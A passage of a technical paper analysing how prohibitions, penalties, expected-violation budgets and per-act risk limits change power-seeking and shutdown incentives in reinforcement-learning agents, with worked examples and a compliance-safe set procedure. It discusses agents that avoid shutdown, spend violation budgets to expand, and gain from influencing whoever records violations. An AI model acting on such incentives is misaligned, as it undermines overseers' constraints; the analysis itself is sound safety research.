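If Stop is the best action for some goal, it is still the best after we forbid some of the alternatives. Prohibitions can therefore make shutdown the best choice for more goals, but they can't make it worse than the alternatives for a goal where it was already best, unless they forbid Stop or something the agent does after it.

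No such rule applies to comparisons between two ways of staying on. Power-seeking is a comparison between actions, so a mask's effect depends on how much it removes from each side. Assuming uniform rewards, Board and Dock both start with POWER 3/4, because the robot can step from either to any of the three states. If walking from Dock to Board is banned, Dock falls to 2/3. Board stays at 3/4, since it loses only the dominated option of alternating between the two. The difference between Board and Off is unchanged, but Board now has more POWER than Dock. Although no state has gained POWER, the robot now has a reason to prefer Board that most goals did not give it before.

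### Three masks on the running example

In the running example, masks can shrink or reverse Expand's advantage. Under the same assumptions as before (average reward and independent draws from one continuous distribution), an action's chance of being optimal is the number of end states it still leads to divided by the number the agent can still reach.

| Prohibited | Stop | Modest | Expand | Share of goals that avoid Stop |
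|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 | 8/9 |
| Two of the six exits beyond Expand | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| Five of the six exits beyond Expand | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Expand, and one of the two exits beyond Modest | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |

Banning two exits makes little difference. Expand is still the best action for more than half of goals, and with uniform rewards the POWER of its junction falls only from 6/7 to 4/5. If the two exits are theft and fraud, for instance, then for most goals the agent still does best by acquiring resources first and using them in one of the four remaining ways.

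Forbidding four exits leaves Expand and Modest tied at two each, and forbidding a fifth puts Modest ahead. The one remaining route through Expand is then a relabeled copy of either route through Modest, so Proposition 6.9 applies with the two actions' roles reversed. The POWER of Expand's junction falls to 1/2, while that of Modest's remains at 2/3. Yet the agent hasn't become much more willing to shut down, because the share of goals that favor one of the other two actions has fallen only from eight-ninths to three-quarters. An observer who watched only for expansion would miss this and think the prohibitions had nearly solved the problem.

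The last mask leaves two end states, one beyond Stop and one beyond Modest. Swapping their rewards turns each goal that favors Stop into one that favors Modest, and vice versa, so every orbit splits evenly. Corollary 6.14 excludes this case from its stricter conclusion by requiring a third end state. The prohibitions had to remove seven of the eight other end states before as many goals favored shutdown as favored its alternatives. If only Expand were forbidden, two-thirds of goals would still favor Modest.

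A prohibition can also strengthen the case for expansion. Suppose the only ban is on one of Modest's two exits. The shares become 1/8 for Stop, 1/8 for Modest and 6/8 for Expand, so Expand is best for three-quarters of goals instead of two-thirds. The agent has gained no new options, and no state has more POWER than before. But for some goals that the banned exit served best, the best remaining option is beyond Expand. A rule against an ordinary way of working could have this effect on an agent that has more ambitious ways available.

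The forbidden end states still have rewards. A goal that rewards only a forbidden end state gives the agent no reason to prefer any action, because the agent can't reach that state. In the orbit of thirteen goals that each reward one state, when two exits are banned, Expand is the best action for four goals, Modest for two and Stop for one. The other six goals produce ties, because four reward a state that the agent only passes through and two reward a forbidden end state. The ratio of 4 to 2 to 1 is the same as in the table.

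### Penalties in place of masks

Designers often leave the forbidden actions available and subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent takes one. A large enough penalty has exactly the same effect as a mask under some conditions. Suppose that every reward lies between r_min and r_max, that every state has a permitted action, and that taking a forbidden action costs *p* once, at that moment. An agent that takes a forbidden action can expect at most r_max/(1 − γ) − *p* from then on. An agent that complies forever is certain of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Complying is therefore always better if

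*p* > (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

When the penalty is above this threshold, no optimal policy takes a forbidden action in any state. Policies that comply never incur the penalty, so it doesn't affect how they rank against each other. The optimal policies are therefore the same as in the restricted process. The POWER of every state is also the same if the penalty is above the threshold for every goal in the average.

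With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The threshold is slightly higher than necessary. In the running example with Expand forbidden, the agent could gain at most 9 from Expand at γ = 0.9, because it collects the start state's reward whatever it does.

Other researchers have proved related results for unsafe states. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, show that, under conditions they set out, some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller respect the safety constraint, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality. They add that it is often impossible to compute the smallest penalty that would do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), the penalty never ends. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −*C* at every step. Suppose that an unsafe action leads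 to such a state within *H* steps. In the worst case the agent collects r_max until then, and comparing this with safe behavior that yields r_min forever gives the requirement

*C* > (r_max − r_min)/γ^*H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, *C* must exceed 0.11 if the unsafe state is one step away and 7.2 if it is twenty steps away, because discounting shrinks a distant punishment.

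As the discount rate approaches 1, a permanent penalty needs only to make the unsafe state worse than the worst ordinary state, but a one-time penalty of fixed size stops working because the threshold (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) grows without limit. Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies ignore transient reward in this limit, since only the long-run average counts. An agent that loses 1,000 units of reward once by taking Expand, and then gets 0.1 more per step than it otherwise could, makes up the loss after ten thousand steps and keeps gaining after that. The figures in the table above are for an agent of this kind, so a one-time penalty on Expand would not reproduce the effect of forbidding it.

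The effect of a penalty, unlike that of a mask, also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a thousand leaves an unpenalized agent's preferences unchanged, but it makes a fixed penalty a thousand times smaller relative to the rewards. Some of Turner and colleagues' results cover every distribution over reward functions, including distributions with no upper limit on rewards. No single finite penalty could replace a mask for all the goals in such a distribution.

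Reboul and colleagues object to penalties because of how they affect learning. In their setting, an action's validity is fixed, so an agent can establish it in one attempt. Rewards may be noisy, and the agent needs many samples to estimate them. A penalty combines validity and reward into one signal, and Reboul and colleagues blame this for the "terrible performance" of penalties as a way to learn a mask. Two designs can therefore have the same optimal policy even though one takes much longer to find it and commits more violations in the process.

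### When a violation is only a risk

The equivalence above assumes that the penalty attaches to the forbidden action. The result is different if the penalty attaches to an event that the action might cause. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses such a case to argue that finite penalties can't generally replace hard constraints. The paper proposes an architecture, also called SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints), for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run.

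In Besanson's example, an agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky one. With probability 1 − ε the risky action brings a reward *G*, and with probability ε it causes a violation that costs *M* and ends the process. The expected reward of the risky action for one step is

(1 − ε)*G* − ε*M*,

which is positive whenever ε < *G*/(*G* + *M*). If *G* is 1 and the penalty is 999, the agent takes the risky action whenever the chance of a violation is below one in a thousand. Besanson concludes that whatever finite penalty the designer chooses, there is an ε small enough to defeat it.

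His calculation is correct, but it assumes that ε is made small enough after the designer has picked *M*. If ε is known beforehand, a finite penalty suffices. With *G* = 1 and ε = 0.01, any penalty above 99 makes the safe action better. The same threshold applies if the agent faces the choice repeatedly until a violation occurs, assuming that nothing is gained or lost after that. The example therefore shows that no single penalty works for every level of risk. It does not establish Besanson's formal proposition, which appears to be the stronger claim that in some settings no finite penalty works at all. The example is compatible with Massiani and colleagues' result, which concerns a penalty chosen for a given system.

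Penalizing the risky action instead of the violation removes the difficulty. If the agent receives a penalty of *M* for taking the action, whether or not a violation follows, the action's expected reward is (1 − ε)*G* − *M*, which is negative for every ε if *M* is at least *G*. A mask also forbids the action regardless of how likely harm is. Besanson's case is therefore not a counterexample to the equivalence between masks and penalties on actions. It does matter for designers who can detect only violations, such as those who penalize an agent after a data leak but have no list of the actions that might cause one.

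Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate how large such a penalty must be when the agent has limited control. They study tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches either a goal state or an unsafe state. Their formula for the size of the penalty is generally

(r_max − r_min) · *D*/*C*,

where *D*, the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish from any starting state. The quantity *C*, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of finishing safely. It is 1 when every move has a certain result and falls toward 0 as the moves become more random, so the penalty grows without limit.

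Their simplest example has four states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the unsafe state is nearer than the goal. When moves are certain, the agent can reach the unsafe state in one step or the goal in two. A penalty of 1 for the unsafe state is too small, because the agent loses less reward by going there than by walking to the goal. The penalty must exceed 2 to change the agent's choice. Controllability is |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* sets how random the moves are. At *p* = 0.45 it is 0.1, so the required penalty is ten times the value calculated from the diameter and the range of rewards alone.

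Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as small as possible. That minimum may be well above zero, so a safe policy can still reach an unsafe state quite often. Suppose the chess robot has the unreliable legs described earlier, and a rule forbids it from choosing to stay at Board. One in ten of its attempts to leave fails, and it remains at Board. If the rule is a mask on the action, the robot has still complied, because it chose to walk. If the rule is a penalty for being at Board after the attempt, the robot has violated it, and the penalty gives the robot a reason to acquire better legs.

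### Keeping the constraint out of the count

A penalty can make the count of goals wrong even where it produces the same behavior as a mask. An orbit is formed by reassigning rewards among the states, and if the penalty is one of those rewards, it moves too.

We could represent the ban on two of the exits beyond Expand by giving each of the two forbidden end states a reward of −1,000 and the other eleven states different ordinary rewards. There are 78 ways to place the two penalties among the thirteen states, and only one puts both where the constraint requires. In the other 77, the agent lacks all or part of the constraint and often has a strong aversion to something permitted. For instance, a penalty on the end state beyond Stop may lead it to give up almost any ordinary reward to avoid shutdown.

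Counting over this whole orbit gives 1/9 for Stop, 2/9 for Modest and 6/9 for Expand, the same shares as with no prohibition. The two penalties are reassigned along with the other rewards, so each of the nine end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. If we hold the penalties in place and reassign only the ordinary rewards, the shares are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, as they are under the mask. The constraint should stay fixed while the goal varies, because we want to know what most goals favor for an agent that has the constraint.

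Masking forbidden actions changes the transitions, which every reward function in an orbit shares, and leaves only the goal in the reward function. Turner and colleagues' theorems then apply unchanged. The theorems do not directly cover a fixed penalty combined with variable rewards, because their orbits reassign the whole reward function, including the penalty.

How a mask is implemented can bring the problem back. In Reboul and colleagues' formal model, an invalid action remains available but sends the agent to an extra "cemetery" state, where it stays forever with reward 0. This is harmless in their setting because ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no permitted action could do worse. If ordinary rewards could be negative, an agent facing a reward of −1 at every permitted step would do better to break the rule and receive 0 from then on. And if the cemetery's reward were included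 in the reassignment, the running example would have eight resting places after the ban on two exits, five of them beyond Expand. Expand would then be best for 5/8 of goals instead of 4/7, and for one goal in eight the best policy would be to take a forbidden action.

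## Limiting the expected amount of violation

Many prohibitions concern events such as injuries, which many ordinary actions have a small chance of causing. Masking all of these actions could leave the agent with almost nothing to do. Designers willing to accept some risk can instead limit the expected amount of violation. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, and its standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

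This model adds a cost function and a budget *d* to an ordinary Markov decision process. The cost c(*s*, *a*) is the expected amount of violation when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent's task is to

maximize E[Σ γ^t · r(*s*_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t · c(*s*_t, *a*_t)] ≤ *d*,

where both sums run over all steps *t* = 0, 1, 2, … If every violation costs 1, the second sum is the number of violations, with later ones discounted. The agent can exceed *d* on some occasions as long as the average over all the ways events might turn out stays within it. If costs are never negative and *d* is 0, the agent can't take any action with a positive cost in a state it might reach. A mask is therefore the special case of a zero budget.

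### The linear program

The problem is easier to solve if we describe a policy by the time it spends on each action. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted time that the agent spends taking action *a* in state *s*. Adding these numbers up over the actions gives the visit distribution. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of the *x*(*s*, *a*), so the agent faces a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums:

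maximize Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · r(*s*)

subject to

- Σ_a *x*(*s′*, *a*) = μ(*s′*) + γ · Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *x*(*s*, *a*), for every state *s′*
- Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · c(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*
- *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0

Here μ(*s′*) is the probability of starting in *s′*, and P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of moving there from *s* after action *a*. The first condition says that the discounted time spent in a state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. For example, the chess robot that alternates between Board and Dock at γ = 0.9 spends 5.26 discounted steps at Board and 4.74 at Dock, and 5.26 = 1 + 0.9 × 4.74.

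A solution also gives the agent a policy. In state *s*, the agent takes action *a* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by its total time in *s*. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) restates Altman's theorem that this policy is optimal and his result that the agent gains nothing by basing its choices on the past as well as the current state.

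The numbers that satisfy the bookkeeping conditions form a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. According to *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008), its corners are the visit distributions of policies that never randomize. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at some corner, so an agent without a budget never needs to randomize. A budget cuts off the part of the polytope that costs more than *d*. Wherever the cut crosses an edge, it creates a new corner that mixes the two corners at the ends of that edge.

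Denardo and colleagues show that with *K* constraints, some optimal policy mixes at most *K* + 1 policies that never randomize, and that these can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomize in at most one state. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with infinitely many states, *K* constraints require at most *K* more actions than a policy without randomization uses. For long-run average reward, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) shows that the agent needs to randomize in at most one state per constraint, provided that every policy without randomization has only one group of states that it keeps revisiting. The running example fails this condition because it has nine separate end states, but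 it is small enough to solve directly.

Randomizing can improve an agent's score considerably. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, describes an agent that starts at Left with probability β and otherwise at Right. The agent cares only about the current step, which it scores on two scales. Being at Right earns +1 on both, and staying at Left earns 0 on both. Moving from Left to Right earns +1 on the first scale and −1 on the second. The agent maximizes its expected score on the first scale while keeping its expected score on the second at 0 or above. If β is 0.75, a policy that doesn't randomize has to stay at Left, and it averages 0.25 on the first scale. The best policy moves from Left with probability 1/3 and averages 0.5.

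The best probability of moving depends on β, even though an agent at Left already knows that it started there. The constraint limits the violation averaged over starting points, so the chance of having started at Right allows more violation at Left. An unconstrained agent does not need to know β, because there is one policy that is best for every starting point.

According to the post, randomizing makes it harder to explain decisions and hold anyone accountable for them. But the post also includes a proof that without randomizing, even determining whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

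### A budget for Expand

Suppose that in the running example, Expand causes a violation with probability 0.1, nothing else can cause one, and a violation doesn't change the agent's later options. As before, the agent maximizes average reward, and the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The budget limits the expected total number of violations, without discounting. A budget for the long-run average would have no effect here, because a single violation at the start contributes nothing to that average. The results below for this example are derived from the definitions, not taken from a published paper.

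An agent that takes Expand with probability *p* has an expected violation of 0.1*p*. If the limit is 0.05, *p* can be at most 1/2. When Expand is best for the agent's goal, the agent takes it half the time and takes the better of Stop and Modest the other half. Expand is best for two-thirds of goals, so the limit lowers the chance of expansion over all goals from 2/3 to 1/3.

| Budget | Chance of Stop | Chance of Modest | Chance of Expand | POWER at the start |
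|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.825 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 or more | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The last column assumes uniform rewards between 0 and 1 and counts only policies within the budget. At a budget of 0.06, Expand and Modest are equally likely, and at any larger budget Expand is again the most likely action. The change is gradual, which is consistent with Zadorojniy and Shwartz's result that, with one constraint, moving the limit within a certain range changes only the mixing probability in the one state where the agent randomizes.

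The table understates how much of the incentive remains. A smaller budget makes the agent take Expand less often, but at every positive budget, two-thirds of goals still favor taking it as often as the budget allows.

### The shadow price

For a goal whose best end state beyond Expand has reward 0.9 and whose best among the other three has reward 0.6, the agent's expected average reward is 0.6 + 0.3*p*. Raising the budget by 0.01 allows *p* to rise by 0.1, which adds 0.03 to this average. The budget's shadow price, the gain per unit of extra budget, is therefore 3. In general, the shadow price is the difference between these two rewards divided by 0.1 if the goal favors Expand, and zero otherwise. With uniform rewards, it averages 1.5 over all goals while the budget is below 0.1, so POWER rises by 0.015 for each extra 0.01 of budget.

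Replacing the budget with a penalty set at its shadow price does not guarantee that the agent stays within the budget. With a penalty of 3 per expected violation, Expand is worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, the same as the alternative, so the agent is indifferent between never expanding, always expanding, and every mixture of the two. With a lower penalty it always expands, and with a higher one it never does, so no penalty singles out the probability of 1/2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that the constrained optimum is one of the policies that maximize reward minus the penalty, but other such policies may break the budget.

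The shadow price also varies between goals. If the two rewards were 0.65 and 0.6, it would be 0.5, and a penalty of 3 per violation would stop that agent from expanding at all. A large enough penalty can reproduce a mask for every goal with bounded rewards, but a fixed penalty per violation can't reproduce a positive budget for even one of these goals.

Penalizing only the excess over the budget works better. For the first goal, always taking Expand exceeds a budget of 0.05 by 0.05, so with a penalty factor η its value is 0.9 − 0.05η, compared with 0.75 for taking Expand half the time. Any η above 3 keeps the agent within the budget for this goal, and any η above 10 does so for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1.

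Engineers use both approaches in training. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as above, with a limit on expected discounted cost. In their review of existing methods, those that adjust the weight on cost during training tend to oscillate and violate the constraint. Methods that penalize only the cost above the limit have no effect until the agent exceeds it, and the abrupt change then disrupts learning. Their algorithm, IP3O, also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its cost below the limit. The bonus levels off when cost is well below the limit, shrinks to zero at the limit, and becomes a penalty above it. They illustrate the risk of too large a bonus with a robot that stays so far from a pond that it never reaches its goal, a rock on the far side.

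Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that their method still solves the original problem if the penalty factor is at least as large as the shadow price. The theorem sets no upper limit on the factor, but the running example suggests that one is needed. With a factor of 5 and the bonus's scale parameter set to 1, an agent with the first goal loses 0.15 of reward but gains a bonus of about 0.24 by never taking Expand instead of taking it half the time, so it leaves its whole budget unused.

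These methods assume that the agent can observe its costs. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) study an agent that can't, and has only examples of experts doing the task safely. Their algorithm estimates how likely a state is to be one that the experts visited, and tries to keep the estimated value of unfamiliar states below that of familiar ones. They argue that judging a whole course of action at once can make an agent too timid, because one unfamiliar step can lead it to reject the whole course. It can also make the agent accept doubtful steps for a high total reward. An agent that learned from experts who never expanded would tend to avoid Expand because it is unfamiliar, whatever its actual risk.

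### Applying the theorems under a budget

The proofs of Turner and colleagues compare finite lists of visit distributions, but an agent that can randomize has infinitely many options. For every goal, some corner of the reduced polytope is optimal, so we can replace the original list with the polytope's finitely many corners. This argument is also derived here.

In the long run, the unconstrained agent has nine corners to choose from, one for each end state. A budget of 0.05 removes the six corners beyond Expand and keeps the three beyond Stop and Modest. It also adds 18 new corners, each a half-and-half mixture of one removed corner and one remaining corner. The agent now has 21 corners, although it can achieve less than before, so the number of corners is a poor measure of how much a budget restricts the agent.

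The theorems also require one set of options to contain a copy of another, made by swapping labels. The swap moves rewards among the states, but the costs stay where they are, as a mask does. Under a budget, the swap must therefore turn every corner of the smaller set into an option that is still within the budget. This is guaranteed if the swap preserves costs as well as options. A swap that lowers costs also works, but one that raises them may put an option over the budget. Checking the corners is enough because every other option is a mixture of them, and a mixture of options within the budget is also within it.

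Swapping Stop's route with one of Modest's doesn't change the amount of violation, which is zero for both. The argument for Modest over Stop therefore holds at every budget, and in the table Modest is always exactly twice as likely as Stop. Swapping Stop's route with one of Expand's raises the violation from zero to 0.1. With a budget below 0.1, the agent can't take this route with certainty, so the theorem no longer shows that Expand tends to beat Stop. Expand is still more likely than Stop whenever the budget exceeds 0.0375.

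The result changes if Modest also has a 0.1 chance of causing a violation. Swaps between Modest and Expand then preserve costs, and Expand is three times as likely as Modest at every positive budget. At a budget of 0.05, the chances are 5/9 for Stop, 1/9 for Modest and 3/9 for Expand. Making Modest risky leaves the chance of Expand at 1/3 and shifts probability from Modest to Stop. At this budget, Stop is more likely than Expand only because it is now the only action with no chance of causing a violation.

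### Unspent budget as a resource

So far the agent has made only one risky choice. If it faces several, what it spends on one is no longer available for the next. We can represent this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The new state is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *b* is the expected cost that the agent may still incur. At each step the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget *b′* to each state that might come next, subject to

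c(*s*, *a*) + γ · E[*b′*] ≤ *b*.

Each *b′* must be large enough that, from there, the agent has at least one policy whose expected violation is no more than *b′*. If the agent randomizes, the inequality applies to the average over its possible choices. The constrained problem is now an ordinary decision problem with a mask that removes any choice that would exceed the limit on expected violation.

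An agent with more remaining budget can do everything it could do with less. Its optimal value is therefore at least as high for every goal, and so is its POWER. We don't need to count over orbits to show this. If we do count, we should reassign rewards only among the original states, so that no goal rewards the agent for having a certain budget left.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.1 and has to travel to the start state of the running example. A slow route carries no risk of a violation, and a shortcut is one step faster but carries a 0.05 risk. The agent arrives with its full budget and POWER 0.9 if it takes the slow route, and with a budget of 0.05 and POWER 0.825 if it takes the shortcut. An agent that maximizes average reward gains nothing from arriving sooner, so no goal favors the shortcut, and the two-thirds of goals that favor Expand favor the slow route. The agent avoids an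 unnecessary risk on the journey but will use its budget later to expand, so an observer who saw only the journey might overestimate how scrupulous it is.

Wei and colleagues mention research on a stricter kind of budget, in which the learning process stops when the budget runs out. For the chess robot, this would have the same effect as being switched off, so most goals would give it reason to use up the budget slowly.

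The agent also benefits from anything that reduces how much of its violation budget each action uses. If it could cut the risk of Expand from 0.1 to 0.05, a budget of 0.05 would allow it to expand every time, and its POWER at the start would rise from 0.825 to 0.9. Better equipment or forecasts could have this effect, as could influence over whoever records the violations, if the agent's constraints permit it to seek such influence.

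### Plans that the agent would later revise

An agent can make a plan that meets its budget and later find that the same budget, applied afresh from that point, would allow a better plan. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives the original example, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces and analyzes it.

In the example, the agent's expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. From the start, the agent moves with probability 1/2 to a region where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state *y*, where it chooses between two actions. Action *a* leads to a region that pays $10 per step. Action *b* leads to one that pays $20 per step, with 0.1 of the time in bad states. If the agent plans to take *b*, its expected share is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which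 is over the limit, so it has to plan on *a*.

If the agent arrives at *y*, it knows it has escaped the first region, and *b* would keep its share of bad time at 0.1, well within the original limit. An agent that began at *y* would choose *b*. This conflicts with Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from wherever the agent has arrived. Most methods for solving Markov decision processes rely on this principle.

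Chong and colleagues preserve a version of the principle by adjusting the limit at *y*. The first region exceeds the limit of 0.125 by 0.075. Since *y* is equally likely, the agent must stay 0.075 below the limit there, which leaves 0.05 and makes *a* optimal. This adjusted limit plays the same role as the remaining budget in the previous section. An agent that applied 0.125 at every state, regardless of what it had committed elsewhere, would choose *b* at *y*, and its expected share from the start would be 0.15, above the original limit.

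Their second example shows the opposite problem. Someone wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke before retirement to 0.3, and has a small chance ε of winning a lottery. If they don't win, living prudently keeps that share 0.1 below the limit. The optimal plan transfers this unused 0.1 to the rare case in which they win, multiplied by (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.01, the extra allowance is 9.9, although a share of time can't exceed 1. Chong and colleagues calculate that whenever ε is below 1/11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings.

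The same reasoning applies to violations. If each violation counts as 1 and the expected total may not exceed 0.05, the agent may plan to commit a violation with certainty in any one situation that arises with probability at most 0.05, provided it commits none elsewhere. A side constraint in Nozick's sense forbids this, because it applies to what the agent does in the situation it is actually in.

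Haviv recommended limits that hold with probability one instead of on average. These would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no plan could satisfy them in Haviv's example, because chance may take the agent to the first region whatever it does. Chong and colleagues suggested restricting the limit to the consequences of the agent's decisions, so that it covers the two regions the agent can choose between and ignores the first. The agent would then plan on *b* and still prefer it on reaching *y*. This brings the budget closer to a side constraint.

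### Limits on the risk of each act

Moral philosophers have a similar difficulty with absolute duties. A duty not to kill doesn't specify how much risk of killing is permissible. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it allows acts that are almost certain to, but if it forbids every act with any risk, it forbids driving to the supermarket. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that absolute constraints would make AI systems safer, and proposes a rule that limits the risk of each act.

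In his model, every act has an expected value and an expected deontic weight, which measures how far the agent can expect to uphold its duties. The agent rounds the expected deontic weight to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, which depends on the context. It chooses the act with the highest rounded weight and breaks ties by unrounded expected value. If killing one person has weight −1 and *n* is 0.02, the weight of a just under 1 percent risk of killing someone rounds to zero, so a high enough expected value can justify taking that risk, but no expected value can justify an act whose weight rounds to −0.02 if another act's weight rounds to zero.

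Barrington prefers his model, which rounds expectations, to an older proposal that rounds small probabilities down to zero. The older proposal treats a tiny risk of killing one person the same as an equal risk of killing a billion. In his model, a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.000001, which rounds to zero, while the same risk of killing a billion has an expected weight of −1,000. His model also gives more plausible advice when every available act is too risky. If one act is very slightly riskier than another but would cure billions of headaches, the two usually round to the same number, so the agent may choose the cure.

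In the running example, a limit of this kind either rules out expansion or has no effect. If a violation has weight −1 and *n* is 0.02, Expand has a rounded weight of −0.1 and the other actions have zero, so the agent never expands. If *n* is 0.25, Expand also rounds to zero and the agent expands for two-thirds of goals, as it would without a constraint. Only a cumulative budget produces the values in between. The agent can't imitate such a budget by tossing a coin that leads to Expand one time in twenty if the rule also applies after the toss. When *n* is 0.02, the toss is allowed because its expected weight is only −0.005, but expanding afterwards is not allowed.

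The limit on each act has a more serious weakness, which Barrington takes up in a footnote. An agent could replace one act that is certain to kill with *n* acts that each have a 1/*n* chance of killing. If each risk is small enough to round to zero, the model permits all *n* acts but forbids the single one. For example, a 1 percent limit would allow a hundred acts with a 0.9 percent risk each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.991^100, or about 60 percent. The expected number of violations is 0.9, and a cumulative budget of 0.05 expected violations would allow only five of these acts.

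This matters for power because an agent can often expand gradually. Suppose it could reach the end states beyond Expand through eleven smaller steps, each with a 0.9 percent risk. Their combined expected violation is 0.099, almost the same as that of Expand. The 1 percent limit forbids Expand but permits all eleven steps, whereas a budget of 0.05 restricts the two routes almost equally.

Limits on each act can also change the value of information. Barrington describes Ronnie, who is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at Amber and knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing would kill Amber, but not firing would lead to many other deaths. If it isn't, firing would only frighten her, and nothing bad would happen if he didn't fire. Suppose a 1 percent risk of killing is permissible. With enough lives at stake, Ronnie ought to fire, but only because he doesn't know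 whether the loaded chamber is next. If he knew that it was, his duty would forbid firing, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to fire.

Barrington uses the case to show that such an agent doesn't maximize expected value, and he thinks its choices are reasonable by its own standards. The case also matters for instrumental convergence, because information normally helps with almost any goal, but Ronnie has a reason not to check the chamber. Even if checking took no effort or risk, it would make him do worse at saving lives, since he would then let the many people die in the one case where firing would save them. By contrast, an agent planning under a cumulative budget can't do worse by having more information, because it can always carry out the plan it would have made without it.

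To deal with the series of small risks, Barrington suggests making the rounding depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. After the first act, *n* would become smaller and the agent could take less risk. The limit would then depend on a running total, much like the remaining budget above. The agent would again have reason to avoid small risks that don't serve its goal, so that it could take more valuable ones later.

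## Keeping future compliance possible as a reason to gain power

An agent with a limited budget of violations has reason to save some of it for later. An agent that may never violate its constraints can also have reason to plan ahead, because an act that obeys them now may leave it unable to obey them later.

The theorems carry over to a restricted process only if it has no dead ends, meaning states where every available action is forbidden. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often assume there are none. Wei and colleagues make this assumption, and they report that earlier work by Shi, Liang and Shroff relied on a known part of the environment where every transition is safe. They also warn that one dangerous action at the start of a task can have cascading effects on later steps. Without such assumptions, an agent that wants to keep complying has to consider where its permitted actions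 lead. The calculations below follow from the definitions and do not come from a published paper.

### The compliance-safe set

The compliance-safe set is the largest set of states from which the agent can go on obeying its constraints forever. More exactly, it is the largest set *K* such that every state *s* in *K* has a permitted action *a* with

P(next state is in *K* | *s*, *a*) = 1.

There is only one largest set, because the union of two sets that meet this condition also meets it. A short procedure finds it:

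1. List all the states.
2. Delete every state that has no permitted action certain to lead to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

The first pass removes the dead ends. Each later pass removes states where every permitted action might lead to a state already removed, so an agent there risks reaching a dead end whatever it does. From any state that remains after the last pass, the agent can always choose a permitted action that is certain to keep it within the remaining states.

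For example, a delivery drone might be forbidden from ever flying over a school. It can rest in two states, Hangar and Charger. In the other four, it is in the air and has to keep moving.

| State | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Hangar | Stay, or take off to Field |
| Charger | Stay, or take off to Field |
| Field | Fly to Charger, or fly to Valley |
| Valley | Fly to Ridge |
| Ridge | Fly to Hangar, but with probability 0.1 the wind carries the drone to Edge |
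| Edge | None, because the only way on is over the school |

The first pass deletes Edge. The second deletes Ridge, where the only permitted action has a one-in-ten chance of leading to Edge. The third deletes Valley, which leads only to Ridge. The fourth deletes nothing, because the drone can stay at Hangar or Charger and can fly from Field to Charger. Hangar, Charger and Field are therefore the compliance-safe set.

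At Field, the rule permits both flights, but a drone that must be certain of never breaking the rule can only fly to Charger, even if all its reward is at Valley. The rule is about a school and doesn't mention batteries, yet it requires such a drone to visit the charger.

Restricting the agent to actions that keep it in *K* is a form of action masking that removes more actions than the rule alone does. Every state in *K* keeps at least one action, so Turner and colleagues' theorems still apply. Like any other mask, this one can increase the share of goals for which expansion is best. In the running example, suppose both end states beyond Modest are dead ends, perhaps because an agent with modest means eventually lacks the resources to comply. The procedure deletes these two states and then the junction before them. Under the earlier assumptions, Stop is now best for 1/7 of goals and Expand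 for 6/7, up from 6/9.

When all transitions are deterministic, control theorists call the compliance-safe set a viability kernel. In reinforcement learning, a filter that blocks actions leading out of such a set is often called a shield.

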